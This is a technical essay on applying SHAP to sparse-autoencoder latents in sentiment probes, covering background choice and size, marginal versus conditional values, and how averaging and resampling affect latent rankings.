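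The mean isn't a real text either, since it puts the example latent at 0.1, a value the latent never takes. This makes no difference in a linear probe, whose average output over the background texts equals its output at their mean. In a nonlinear probe, the two can differ. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(x − 1) on this latent outputs 0 at the mean, but it outputs 1 on 5% of the texts, so its average is 0.05. This gap is tiny, but gaps like it are why DeepExplainer and Integrated Gradients gave different results on Xie and Al-Moubayed's network. A sample of real texts is a better background for a nonlinear probe.

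Drawing the background from one class helps explain why a review was classified as positive rather than negative. Suppose the example latent is active in 1% of negative reviews and 9% of positive ones. When the latent is active, its SHAP value is 1.58 with the negative reviews as background and 1.46 with the positive ones. The change is small for one latent, but the changes across all latents add up to the difference between the two classes' average log-odds.

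The same effect can mislead readers who don't know what the background is. *Fool SHAP*, which *RelShap* (2026) cites, showed that a manipulated or heavily skewed background can substantially distort SHAP explanations. For example, if the background for a film-review probe consisted of encyclopedia articles, any latent that fires on film vocabulary and has some weight in the probe would get credit on almost every review. According to *RelShap*, the background can come from the training data alone or from all the data, as long as the two have similar distributions. For a probe, a random sample of training texts is a sensible default.

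The background can be a matched text, which is the same text with one change, such as a deleted word. Each latent's SHAP value in a linear probe is then its weight times its change in activation, so a latent with the same activation in both texts gets 0 even if it dominates the prediction. This background works well for finding which latents account for an edit's effect on the probe, but poorly for testing whether SHAP can find the latents that an edit changed, because unchanged latents always score 0. Xie and Al-Moubayed noticed this problem in their tests with edited sentences and used their ordinary training background instead.

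The background can also be a set of texts similar to the one being explained, which is a middle option between the whole training set and a single matched text. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) takes this approach with unusual patterns of power use. For a medical clinic, using similar cases as the background reduced the variation in SHAP values across anomalies by about 36% with three SHAP estimators. For a retail store, the reduction was statistically significant with only one estimator. Lower variation doesn't make the values more accurate, though. Similar cases also have similar predictions, so SHAP may just have a smaller difference in predictions to divide among the features.

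### How many texts a sparse latent needs

The usual background is 100 randomly chosen training examples, as the shap documentation suggests, and Xie and Al-Moubayed also use this. In ordinary tabular data, each example provides information about every variable. Every patient has a heart rate, for instance. But a given latent is zero on most texts, so 100 texts provide much less information about it.

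The number of background texts that activate a latent follows a binomial distribution. If a latent is active on 5% of texts, a sample of 100 contains an average of 5 such texts, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Rarer latents are often not active on any text in the sample.

| Activation frequency | Active texts in a sample of 100 | Chance of none in 100 | Chance of none in 1,000 | Texts needed for a 10% error in the mean |
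|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 ± 2.2 | 0.6% | about 0 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 1 ± 1.0 | 37% | 0.004% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 90% | 37% | 99,900 |

The last column assumes that the latent has the same activation whenever it is on. If the activation varies, the mean needs more texts.

The error matters more when a latent is inactive than when it is active. If the sample happens to contain 2 texts that activate the example latent, its SHAP value is 1.57 when active and −0.03 when inactive. With 8 such texts, the values are 1.47 and −0.13. The active value hardly changes, but the inactive one quadruples. The error is also the same for every text explained with that background, so averaging over more texts doesn't remove it.

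A latent that never activates in the background sample has a background mean of zero. The explanation then compares some latents with their average activation and others with zero, and the output doesn't show which. The library's additivity check can't detect this problem, because the SHAP values always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the background, whichever background is used.

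Each of the 116 latents in Xie and Al-Moubayed's small network is active on at least 5% of the validation sentences, so a background of 100 texts has less than a 1% chance of missing any given one. Their linear probe also uses at least about 1,200 rarer latents, which are more likely to be missed.

For a linear probe, only the mean of the background data matters, and finding it once over the whole training set takes very little computation. Using all 47,144 of Xie and Al-Moubayed's training sentences reduces the typical error in the example latent's SHAP value from 0.035 to 0.0016. A latent active on 0.1% of texts would appear only about 47 times, so its estimated mean would still be off by about 15%. However, that mean is so close to zero that the error has almost no effect on the SHAP value.

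By default, the shap library draws 100 random rows from a larger background without telling the user or fixing the seed, so passing it the whole training set isn't enough to get this result. Xie and Al-Moubayed avoid this by setting `max_samples` to the full size of their background. With a linear probe, one can also skip the library and apply the formula directly.

A nonlinear probe has to process every background text, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of texts, but it is still manageable for a small network. Running DeepExplainer on Xie and Al-Moubayed's network with all 47,144 training sentences as background would take about 350 million multiplications per explained sentence, or about a second on a laptop. KernelExplainer would be practical only with a much smaller sample.

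### What studies of background size have found

Xie and Al-Moubayed use the same 100 background texts throughout, so their results don't show how much the choice of texts matters. The studies that vary the background use other kinds of data, mostly tables with at most a few dozen variables.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, trained a neural network to predict deaths among intensive-care patients from measurements such as blood pressure and glucose. For each background size, from 100 to 1,000 patients, they drew 100 random samples from the training data and ran DeepExplainer with each one. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 patients reduced the variance of the SHAP values by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the variable. Sampling theory predicts a factor of about 10.

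The rankings remained less stable than the values. Yuan and colleagues ranked the variables by the total size of their SHAP values, split each ranking into quarters and compared the rankings in pairs using two measures. The Jaccard index is the number of variables that two quarters share divided by the number that appear in either. The other measure, a version of the machine translation score BLEU, depends on whether neighbouring variables appear in the same order. Both equal 1 for identical rankings.

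| Background size | Same variables in each quarter (Jaccard) | Same order within each quarter (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.432 |
| 500 | 0.904 | 0.557 |
| 1,000 | 0.924 | 0.644 |

Even with 1,000 patients, the background considerably affected the exact order of the variables, but it had much less effect on which ones were near the top. Agreement was higher in the top and bottom quarters than in the middle ones, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more reliable for the most and least important variables. Part of this pattern probably comes from the measure, because a variable can leave the top or bottom quarter in only one direction but can leave a middle quarter in either.

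Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, trained several kinds of model on four tabular datasets and explained individual predictions five times each, with a new background of 100 examples each time. In one case, a model was 94% confident that a loan applicant was a bad credit risk, but no two of the five explanations had the same top three features. This case doesn't isolate the effect of the background, because the explainer also sampled coalitions.

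Their largest credit dataset gives cleaner evidence because it has only 10 features. The explainer could go through every coalition, so the background is the likely source of the variation. For a transformer model, two explanations of the same prediction had different top features 43% of the time and different top threes 49% of the time. With 1,600 background examples, the top three still differed 19% of the time. The SHAP values changed very little, but several features had nearly equal values, so small changes reordered them.

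Hwang and colleagues also tried summarising the training data with K-means, which replaces the sample with the centres of 100 clusters, but this didn't solve the problem. Repeated runs agreed well with one another but often disagreed with an explanation that used the full training set. For a decision tree on the same credit data, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with K-means and in only 6% with random samples. The K-means explanations are stable because they consistently use a slightly different baseline from the full training set.

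K-means could do worse on sparse latents. Hwang and colleagues round each coordinate of a cluster centre to the nearest value in the data. A latent whose value is always 0 or 2 would round to 0 in every cluster where it is active on less than half of the texts. A latent active on 5% of texts could round to 0 in most or all of the clusters, turning the background into a zero baseline for that latent.

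Some problems need far fewer examples. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement substitute, compared backgrounds of 50 to 200 examples for models with 7 to 23 features and found negligible differences between 150 and 200. But on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, Hwang and colleagues found that two runs disagreed on the top three features in about 80% of comparisons, although coalition sampling also contributed to this.

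Neither these studies nor the applications of attribution to latents described earlier vary the background for SAE latents. The studies' percentages don't carry over to latents, because the error depends on how often each latent is active, how close the SHAP values are to one another, and the kind of probe. A linear probe with the full training mean as its background has no variation from background sampling. For a nonlinear probe, one can repeat the attribution with several independent backgrounds and see which latents stay near the top.

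### Marginal and conditional values

After choosing a representative sample, you still have to decide how to use it to handle absent latents. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses the expected output given the known latents, which gives conditional Shapley values. Copying the absent latents' values from background texts, whether or not they fit the known ones, gives marginal Shapley values. The two can differ for SAE latents because latents for related concepts tend to fire together.

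The difference is clearest with two duplicate latents, A and B, which always have the same activation. As before, they are active on 5% of texts at a value of 2. The probe gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0, and its intercept is 0. For a text that activates both, the coalitions have these worths:

| Known latents | Marginal worth | Conditional worth |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.08 | 0.08 |
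| A | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| both | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Marginal and conditional filling-in differ when only B is known. Marginal filling-in takes A's value from a random background text, where A is usually off. Conditional filling-in turns A on, because A must be on whenever B is. The marginal SHAP values are therefore 1.52 for A and 0 for B, while the conditional SHAP values are 0.76 for each, even though the probe ignores B.

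In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a similar pair of identical inputs to argue that marginal values are right in principle, not just easier to compute. They treat a function's inputs as the causes of its output, so they measure B's effect by setting B and leaving A at its usual distribution. Filling in A conditionally on B lets B's value change the expected value of A, so B gets credit for A's effect.

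They also compared the two methods on linear functions, taking a feature's weight times its distance from the mean as the correct attribution. Marginal values came closer to it on both simulated and real data. But this formula is the marginal Shapley value of a linear function, so the experiment is not evidence that marginal values are more correct than conditional ones.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show that unused features can receive credit with real data as well as in contrived examples. They trained a linear model on medical data from 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values gave all seven some credit. In a fairness audit, this could make a model appear to use a protected characteristic that it ignores.

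They also found that conditional values can fail to distinguish between features when exact feature values rarely repeat. The obvious way to estimate a conditional expectation is to average the model's output over the training examples that match the known values. If any known value is unique to the example being explained, only that example matches. When every value is unique, the first feature added gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same value.

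Matching texts on exact activations works badly for SAE latents. Many texts have a zero for the same latent, but an active latent usually has an activation that no other text matches exactly. The value of any one active latent would then identify the text, so all the active latents would get equal credit, regardless of their weights in the probe. Texts can be matched approximately instead, but Sundararajan and Najmi note that it is unclear how close the match should be, and their attributions changed with the closeness they chose.

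Other ways of estimating conditional values need a model of the features' joint distribution, which *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes is typically unknown. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give an exact method for linear models that assumes the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. That assumption fits poorly when a latent is zero on 95% of texts. The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of features, so 116 latents would require sampling coalitions.

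Conditional values don't remove the instability between runs either. Hwang and colleagues compared conditional and marginal values on a small diabetes dataset, with five runs of each. For one model, the top feature changed at least once for 8 of 79 patients with conditional values and for 11 with marginal values. For another model, the counts were 10 and 13.

Marginal values are criticized mainly because they depend on the model's output for impossible inputs. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, warns that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on one another, partly because the model's output on combinations absent from its training data has little practical relevance. Filling in latents marginally creates many such combinations. If a sentence and a background text each activate 23 of the 116 latents, a mixture of the two can have from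 0 to 46 active. It can also contain a latent for praise of an actor's performance without the latents that normally fire with it.

This can produce attributions for effects that never occur. Suppose a network contains the unit ReLU(A − B) for the duplicate latents. A and B are equal on every text, so the unit always outputs 0 and can't affect any prediction. Take a text with both latents at 2 and a background text with both at 0. Switching on A first raises the unit's output to 2, and then switching on B brings it back to 0. Switching on B first has no effect, nor does adding A afterwards. Averaging over the two orders gives A a marginal value of 1 and B a marginal value of −1. A linear probe is less vulnerable to this objection because its latents don't interact.

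Supporters of conditional values also object that marginal values neglect the data. *InstaSHAP* (2025) says marginal values overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistical structure, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites the argument that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. This is a strong argument if the question is what output to expect after learning some of the features. Janzing and colleagues instead ask how the output would change if someone changed the features.

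Chen and colleagues think both approaches are useful. Their example for marginal values is a bank's model for predicting loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of the top features to their means. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they used the marginal ranking. This is unsurprising, because in a linear model the marginal value is exactly how much the log-odds change when a feature is set to its mean. But an applicant who wants a different decision from that model also needs to know how much each feature changes the prediction.

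Their example for conditional values uses measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted a linear model with an L1 penalty and ranked the genes by average absolute Shapley value. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did. When several genes are correlated, the L1 penalty tends to keep only a few of them, and the rest get marginal values of zero.

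Xie and Al-Moubayed's linear probe has the same kind of penalty. Marginal values are still the right choice for finding which latents a particular probe uses. But if the aim is to find every latent that carries information about sentiment, a zero may only mean that the probe kept a similar latent instead.

An alternative to conditional values is to fit a model that spreads weight among correlated features. Chen and colleagues also fitted an Elastic Net, which tends to do this because it adds a penalty on squared weights. Marginal values then share the credit too, without estimating a conditional distribution. For latents, this is much easier than computing conditional Shapley values.

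Another option is to treat strongly correlated latents as a single player. In the example with duplicates, A and B together get 1.52 under both methods, so the methods no longer disagree, but the combined value doesn't show which of the two the probe uses. Grouping may also make the values less sensitive to the background. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), which groups related variables and stretches of time in time series, explained one example from each of four datasets using ten different backgrounds. Its attributions changed much less than KernelSHAP's, but four examples are too few to show how well this would work for latents.

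The literature often calls marginal values "interventional", which is confusing in work on language models. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) explains that the term refers to interventions on the prediction algorithm's inputs, and it reserves "causal" for values that also account for how the features affect one another in the real world. Xie and Al-Moubayed call their SHAP values for the linear probe interventional because the calculation changes the probe's inputs, not the language model's activations.

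## From per-example values to a ranking of latents

SHAP gives each latent a separate value for every text. Finding which latents a probe relies on across a dataset requires combining thousands of these values into one score per latent and sorting the latents by score. There are several ways to average the values, and two of them can rank the same latents in opposite orders.

### What each average measures

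The differences are easy to see for an on–off latent that is active on a share $p$ of texts, always at value $a$, and has weight $w$ in a linear probe. Its background mean is $pa$, so its SHAP value is $wa(1-p)$ when it is active and $-wap$ when it is inactive. In the table, $p_c$ is the share of texts in class $c$ that activate the latent.

| Average | Score of the on–off latent | What it measures |
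|---|---|---|
| Mean signed SHAP | 0 | How the explained texts differ from the background |
| Mean absolute SHAP | $2p(1-p)a\lvert w\rvert$ | How much the latent moves predictions, over all texts |
| Mean over active examples | $wa(1-p)$ | How much the latent moves a prediction when it fires |
| Mean within class $c$ | $wa(p_c-p)$ | How the latent separates the class from the average text |

Features are usually ranked by mean absolute SHAP. SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, the library's standard summary chart, uses this order by default. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to pick the features for a table that describes a model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues ranked genes by it, and Yuan and colleagues ranked by total size, which gives the same order.

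Xie and Al-Moubayed average signed SHAP values over 2,000 held-out sentences. They keep the signs because they want the scores to predict the direction of an intervention's effect as well as its size. To rank latents by importance, they take the absolute value of each average, whereas mean absolute SHAP takes absolute values before averaging. A latent with SHAP values of +1 and −1 on two texts has a mean absolute SHAP of 1, but the absolute value of its signed mean is 0.

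### Why the signed mean cancels

In a linear probe, the signed mean has a short formula, which Xie and Al-Moubayed also give. Averaging $w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$ over the explained texts leaves the weight times a difference between two sample means:

$$\Phi_j = w_j\big(\bar{x}_j^{\,\text{eval}} - \bar{x}_j^{\,\text{bg}}\big)$$

The first mean is over the explained texts and the second is over the background. Xie and Al-Moubayed draw both at random from splits of the same dataset, so the two means estimate the same number. The expected value of $\Phi_j$ is therefore zero for every latent, however much the probe relies on it. What remains is sampling error. If $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the latent's activation across texts, the standard deviation of the score is

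$$\mathrm{SD}(\Phi_j) = |w_j|\,\sigma_j\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{eval}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{bg}}}}$$

With 2,000 explained texts and 100 background texts, this is $0.102\,|w_j|\sigma_j$. About 95% of the variance comes from the background because it has far fewer texts.

$\Phi_j$ has the same sign as the weight if the latent is more active in the explained texts than in the background, and the opposite sign otherwise. For a common latent, the two cases are nearly equally likely. This could be one reason the probe's raw weights predicted the direction of steering effects better than averaged SHAP values did in Xie and Al-Moubayed's tests.

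The size of the score tends to grow with $|w_j|\sigma_j$, but it is a noisy measure of it. If one latent has twice the $|w_j|\sigma_j$ of another, and the errors are independent and roughly normal, the first gets the larger score only about 70% of the time. With a ratio of five, this rises to 87%. One can avoid this noise by computing $|w_j|\sigma_j$ directly, since it is the standard deviation of the latent's SHAP values across texts.

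More data makes the score smaller but not more meaningful:

| Background texts | Explained texts | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | $0.102\,\lvert w_j\rvert\sigma_j$ |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | $0.039\,\lvert w_j\rvert\sigma_j$ |
| 47,144 | 2,000 | $0.023\,\lvert w_j\rvert\sigma_j$ |
| 47,144 | 10,103 | $0.011\,\lvert w_j\rvert\sigma_j$ |

The last row uses Xie and Al-Moubayed's entire training and held-out sets. Using the full training mean as the background improves individual SHAP values, but the signed average keeps shrinking towards zero.

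The cancellation also occurs with nonlinear probes. When exact Shapley values are computed for one explained text against one background text, swapping the two texts changes the sign of every latent's value. This is because each order in which latents switch from background to actual values can be run backwards after the swap, which reverses every change in the probe's output. When both texts come from the same distribution, a pair is as likely as its swap, so the expected signed mean is zero for any probe.

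DeepExplainer's approximate values also cancel on Xie and Al-Moubayed's small network, because swapping the two texts reverses each latent's change but leaves DeepExplainer's ratios of output change to input change the same. When Integrated Gradients starts from the mean of the background, a text can't be swapped with that mean, so the signed average may not cancel completely in a nonlinear probe. This may partly explain why DeepExplainer and Integrated Gradients ranked the latents so differently on this network.

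Xie and Al-Moubayed also report sign consistency alongside the signed mean. This is the share of texts on which a latent's SHAP value has the majority sign, and it should show how well the average represents individual texts. For sparse latents, however, it mostly measures sparsity. Suppose a latent has a positive weight and is active on 5% of texts. If it is active anywhere in the background, it gets a positive value on those texts and a small negative value on the other 95%. Its sign consistency is then high, at 0.95, but the majority sign is the opposite of the weight's.

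Signed means are useful when the two sets of texts differ on purpose. If someone trains a probe on film reviews and applies it to restaurant reviews, $\Phi_j$ with a film-review background is latent $j$'s contribution to the change in average log-odds between the two sets. The contributions of all latents add up to the whole change, so a few large ones can show why the probe labels every restaurant review positive.

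A zero baseline also prevents the cancellation. *MinShap* defines a latent's contribution as the expected change in the model's output when the latent joins a given set, with all latents outside the set held at zero. In a linear probe, this contribution is $w_j$ times the latent's mean activation, so it always has the sign of the weight. The drawback, as with any zero baseline, is that latents that are nearly always on get credit.

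### Scores that keep a direction

The signed mean becomes informative when averaged within a class. The background section used a latent with weight 0.8 that is active at a value of 2 on 9% of positive reviews and 1% of negative ones. If half the reviews are positive, its mean activation is 0.10 overall, 0.18 among positive reviews and 0.02 among negative ones. Its mean SHAP values are therefore 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 for the positive class and 0.8 × (−0.08) = −0.064 for the negative class. Averaging over both classes gives 0, even though the latent separates them.

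With 100 background texts, the background alone contributes an error of about 0.035 to each class mean, more than half of the mean itself. But it is the same error in both classes, so it drops out of the difference between them:

$$\Phi_j^{+}-\Phi_j^{-} = w_j\big(\bar{x}_j^{+}-\bar{x}_j^{-}\big)$$

Here the difference is 0.128. If the evaluation set has 1,000 reviews of each class, the standard error is about 0.015, whatever the background. This makes the class difference a much better basis for a signed ranking of a linear probe's latents. Xie and Al-Moubayed use the part in brackets, without the weight, as a baseline for choosing groups of latents to steer with. This baseline needs no probe, so it doesn't show whether a probe uses the latent.

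A latent that helps the probe tell the classes apart gets a positive class difference, whether it raises or lowers the log-odds when it fires. A latent for insults with a weight of −0.8, active on 1% of positive reviews and 9% of negative ones, also gets +0.128, although it lowers the log-odds and the other latent raises them. The mean over active examples distinguishes the two, because it has the sign of the weight whenever the latent's activation is above the background mean.

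One should also split the texts by their true labels, not by the probe's predictions. A latent that adds to the log-odds makes the probe more likely to classify a text as positive, so it will be more active in the texts predicted positive even if it has nothing to do with sentiment. Its class difference would then look like evidence that it tracks sentiment.

In a nonlinear probe, a latent's effect may not have a single direction. Kim and colleagues prove this with a function that depends on the square of one feature and linearly on another. If the squared feature is symmetric around zero, it can have the larger mean absolute SHAP and still have a coefficient of exactly zero in the best linear fit, because positive and negative values of the same size have the same effect. Latent activations can't be negative, but a network can still respond to a latent in both directions, for example by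 treating mild praise as a good sign and gushing praise as sarcasm.

Their solution is to fit a linear regression to the model's output using the top-ranked features, and to report each coefficient and its confidence interval beside the SHAP score. In a model of Californian house prices, average household occupancy ranked second by mean absolute SHAP, but its coefficient was −0.028, with an interval that includes zero (−0.122 to 0.066). Median income ranked first and had a clearly positive coefficient of 0.780. The same method would work for the logit of a small network that takes latents as input. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they ignore the uncertainty in selecting the top features.

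Even an average of measured effects can hide subgroups. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes an SAE latent that seemed important for a task where the model must work out which of two people received something. The average effect was real, but the latent was involved only when the prompt mentioned the names in one of the two possible orders. In a second case, the average effect of steering rose smoothly with steering strength, but a substantial fraction of examples moved the opposite way. The note recommends publishing the variance along with the mean. For SHAP values of latents, a histogram or beeswarm plot shows the spread better than a single number, because the inactive texts appear as a separate cluster.

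### How activation frequency orders the absolute mean

Mean absolute SHAP doesn't cancel, and for most purposes it is a reasonable default. For the on–off latent it equals

$$p\cdot a|w|(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot a|w|p = 2p(1-p)\,a|w|$$

For rare latents, this is nearly proportional to how often they fire. Three latents show how strong the effect can be. The fifth column is the change in the probe's log-odds from setting the latent to zero on a text that activates it.

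| Share of texts active | Activation | Weight | Mean absolute SHAP | Effect of removal when active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 2 | 0.8 | 0.152 | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 2 | 0.02 | 10 |

The two columns rank the latents in opposite orders. The third latent can overturn almost any prediction by itself, because adding 10 to the log-odds raises a probability of 1% to over 99%. Yet it ranks last by mean absolute SHAP, with a tenth of the score of a latent that has little effect on any one text.

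Both orders are valid. Over 100,000 texts, the first latent shifts 50,000 predictions a little and the third shifts 100 predictions a lot. The first is more useful for summarising the probe's typical behaviour, and the third for explaining a handful of bizarre misclassifications. However, a chart of the top 20 latents by mean absolute SHAP probably won't include the third.

The two terms in the formula are equal, so exactly half of the score comes from texts on which the latent is inactive. Ablating an inactive latent to zero changes nothing in the language model, so such ablations cannot test that half. With a zero baseline, the score would be $pa|w|$, all of it from active texts, but it would still be proportional to frequency.

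The beeswarm plot's documentation warns that the default order favours broad average impact over rare but large impact, and suggests the maximum absolute value as an alternative. Sorting by the maximum would reverse the order of the three latents. However, each latent's score then comes from a single text, so one strange input can send a latent to the top, and the scores tend to rise as one explains more texts.

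The mean over active examples is less fragile, at 0.20, 1.52 and 9.99 for the three latents, but it can rest on very few texts. In a sample of 2,000 texts, the third latent would be active on two on average, and there is a 14% chance that it would be active on none. It is safer to report each latent's activation frequency alongside its mean SHAP value when active, and to leave out or flag latents with fewer than, say, 20 active texts. For an on–off latent, twice the product of these two numbers is the mean absolute SHAP value, so readers can still recover the usual ranking.

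Xie and Al-Moubayed's 5% frequency filter limits the problem by removing latents like the third one, but frequency still affects the scores of the rest. The factor $2p(1-p)$ rises from 0.095 at a frequency of 5% to 0.5 at 50%, so a latent at 5% needs about five times the effect per text to get the same score as one at 50%.

### Rare latents and the wrong sign

The standard deviation of the signed mean treats errors in both directions alike, but for a rare latent the errors are skewed. The number of active texts in a background sample can be far above its expected value but only slightly below it, because the count can't go below zero.

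Take a latent that is active on 1% of texts, with a positive weight. A background of 100 texts should contain one text that activates it, and 2,000 explained texts should contain about 20. If the explained texts contain exactly 20, the score depends only on the count in the background:

| Background texts that activate the latent | Probability | Signed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | $+0.01\,wa$ |
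| 1 | 37% | 0 |
| 2 | 18% | $-0.01\,wa$ |
| 3 | 6% | $-0.02\,wa$ |
| 4 or more | 2% | $-0.03\,wa$ or lower |

The score can't rise much above $+0.01\,wa$, but it can fall several times that far below zero. Overall, the latent gets the right sign slightly more often than the wrong one, but scores that are large in magnitude occur only when the latent is over-represented in the background, and they have the wrong sign.

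This leads to the conjecture that when many rare latents are ranked by the size of their signed mean, the top ones will tend to be those that are active too often in the background by chance, and their means will tend to have the opposite sign to their weights. Xie and Al-Moubayed's linear probe has about 1,200 latents below the 5% threshold. If each were active on 1% of texts, about 95 would be active on three or more background texts and about 22 on four or more, which is enough to fill a top 20.

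Whether this happens in practice depends on the weights and activations. A latent with four active background texts, a weight of 0.8 and an activation of 2 scores −0.048. The 50% latent from the previous table typically scores about 0.02 in either direction, so the rare latent would outrank it. But if rare latents have small weights or weak activations in a real probe, common latents will fill the top places and the effect will be hard to see.

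A weaker version of the problem should remain among the 116 latents that pass the filter. If a latent is active on exactly 5% of texts, a background of 100 texts should include five on which it is active. The chance of ten or more is 2.8% and the chance of none is 0.6%, so an error of at least five texts is almost five times as likely to give the wrong sign as the right one.

The test is cheap, and Xie and Al-Moubayed have published their code. One would keep the language model, the SAE, the probe and the 2,000 explained sentences fixed, draw 1,000 new backgrounds of 100 training sentences, and recompute $\Phi_j$ each time. This takes only column means of activations that are already on disk. The conjecture makes three predictions:

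- The top 20 in each run will be active in the background more often than in the training set as a whole.
- More than half of them will have the opposite sign to their weight.
- With the full training mean as background, the scores will shrink by a factor of about 4.5 and the excess of wrong signs will largely disappear.

If the same latents rank highest with the same signs in most runs, either the conjecture is wrong or the training and held-out sentences differ in a way that a random split should have prevented. Xie and Al-Moubayed found negative correlations between averaged SHAP values and the measured direction of effects in some of their tests, which would fit the conjecture but could have other causes.

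### Redrawing the background and the explained texts

An unlucky background can also distort mean absolute SHAP. For the latent active on 5% of texts with weight 0.8, the long-run score is 0.152, but it is 0.109 if the background contains two active texts and 0.195 if it contains eight. For a latent active on 1% of texts, the score can differ by a factor of four between a background with no active texts and one with three. If many latents have similar importance, their ranking will change considerably from one background to the next.

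The standard way to put an interval on an average is the bootstrap, which resamples the explained texts many times and recomputes the score each time. For the signed mean, this misses almost all of the uncertainty because the background stays fixed. With 2,000 explained texts and a background of 100, the intervals would be too narrow by a factor of 4.6. It is better to resample both sets in every round. With a linear probe and the full training mean as background, resampling the explained texts is nearly enough.

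Top-$k$ overlap, the share of the top $k$ latents that two runs have in common, is a simple measure of how stable the ranking is as a whole. Intervals on single scores don't show this. The measure needs a comparison with chance, because the overlap expected by chance depends on the number of latents. Two random selections of 20 overlap by 17% on average when drawn from 116 latents, and by 1.5% when drawn from 1,300. If every latent had the same $|w_j|\sigma_j$, rankings by signed mean from two independent backgrounds would overlap hardly more than random selections do.

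Xie and Al-Moubayed repeat one of their analyses with ten random seeds. The set of 20 latents they test changes between seeds, but the background and the probe stay the same, so the repetition can't show whether the SHAP scores themselves are unstable.

Kim and colleagues report much more encouraging results for small samples. They ranked the features of random forests by mean absolute SHAP over 50, 100 or 300 explained rows, and compared these rankings with a reference ranking from up to 600 rows. They used seven tabular datasets, with 20 random splits of each. Even with 50 rows, the average overlap with the reference's top features was between 92% and 100%, and the average rank correlation was at least 0.96.

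There are good reasons not to expect this from latents. The datasets have few features, and two of them have only four or five usable ones, so a high overlap is almost guaranteed. The features are measurements such as temperature or income, which have an informative value in every row. A latent active on 1% of texts has a 61% chance of being inactive on all 50. In that case, with an accurate background mean, its score would be half its long-run score and would come entirely from its being inactive. Across samples of 50 texts, the standard deviation of its score would be about 70% of its long-run score. Reducing this to 11% would take 2,000 texts. The experiment also varied the explained rows but not the background rows, which are the larger source of error in a setup like Xie and Al-Moubayed's.

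In another experiment, Kim and colleagues changed the definition of importance instead of the sample size, ranking the features of small neural networks in six ways that all use Shapley values. The top five features by conditional SHAP and the top five by marginal SHAP overlapped by only 52% to 70%, depending on the dataset. So a ranking can be very stable under resampling and still depend heavily on how the analyst defined importance.

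Small changes in wording are another source of variation. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the latents active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same noun after an adjective, as in "yellow shovel". In the language models studied, the adjective added latents but also switched off some that had been active on the noun alone. A TopK SAE like the one for GPT-2 Small has a fixed number of active latents, so whenever a new one comes on, another must switch off. A sensible check is therefore to paraphrase the explained texts without changing their sentiment, recompute the scores and see which latents keep their ranks.

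### Refitting the probe and retraining the SAE

SHAP explains one probe, and another probe with the same accuracy may use other latents. Xie and Al-Moubayed fix the random seed of their logistic regression, which makes their results reproducible but not necessarily stable. The objective of an L1-penalised logistic regression has no separate local optima, so differences between seeds mean either that the solver stopped early or that several sets of latents fit about equally well.

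Resampling the training sentences is a harder test than changing the seed because it also includes uncertainty from the data. One can refit the probe on 100 bootstrap samples, for example, and record how often each latent keeps a non-zero weight and how often it reaches the top 20. Two latents that carry nearly the same information may each appear in about half of the fits, which makes both look unreliable. Adding their SHAP values before ranking, as with the grouped players discussed earlier, shows whether the pair is stable even when the individual latents are not.

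The most demanding check is to retrain the SAE. This changes the list of latents, so latent 500 in one SAE has no connection with latent 500 in another, and one has to match latents before comparing their ranks. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm that pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the total similarity of their vectors. They match encoder and decoder vectors separately. Because the algorithm has to match every latent, it can pair the same two latents in both matchings even if they point in fairly different directions, so they also apply a stricter criterion that requires high similarity.

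In one experiment, SAEs trained on different amounts of data were each compared with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Over the same range, the SAEs reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference did, and the accuracy of single-latent probes hardly changed. Good scores on these standard tests therefore don't imply that another SAE with similar scores would contain the same latents.

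This experiment varied the amount of data but not the random seed. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different latents. They also cite a later, more reassuring study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that the latents that vary between seeds carry little predictive signal.

If the 29% applied equally to all latents, only about 6 of a top 20 would have a close counterpart in the other SAE. The share could be higher at the top of a SHAP ranking, because training the probe selected those latents for their predictive signal. Gerasimov and colleagues' result also suggests this, but neither study examined SHAP rankings.

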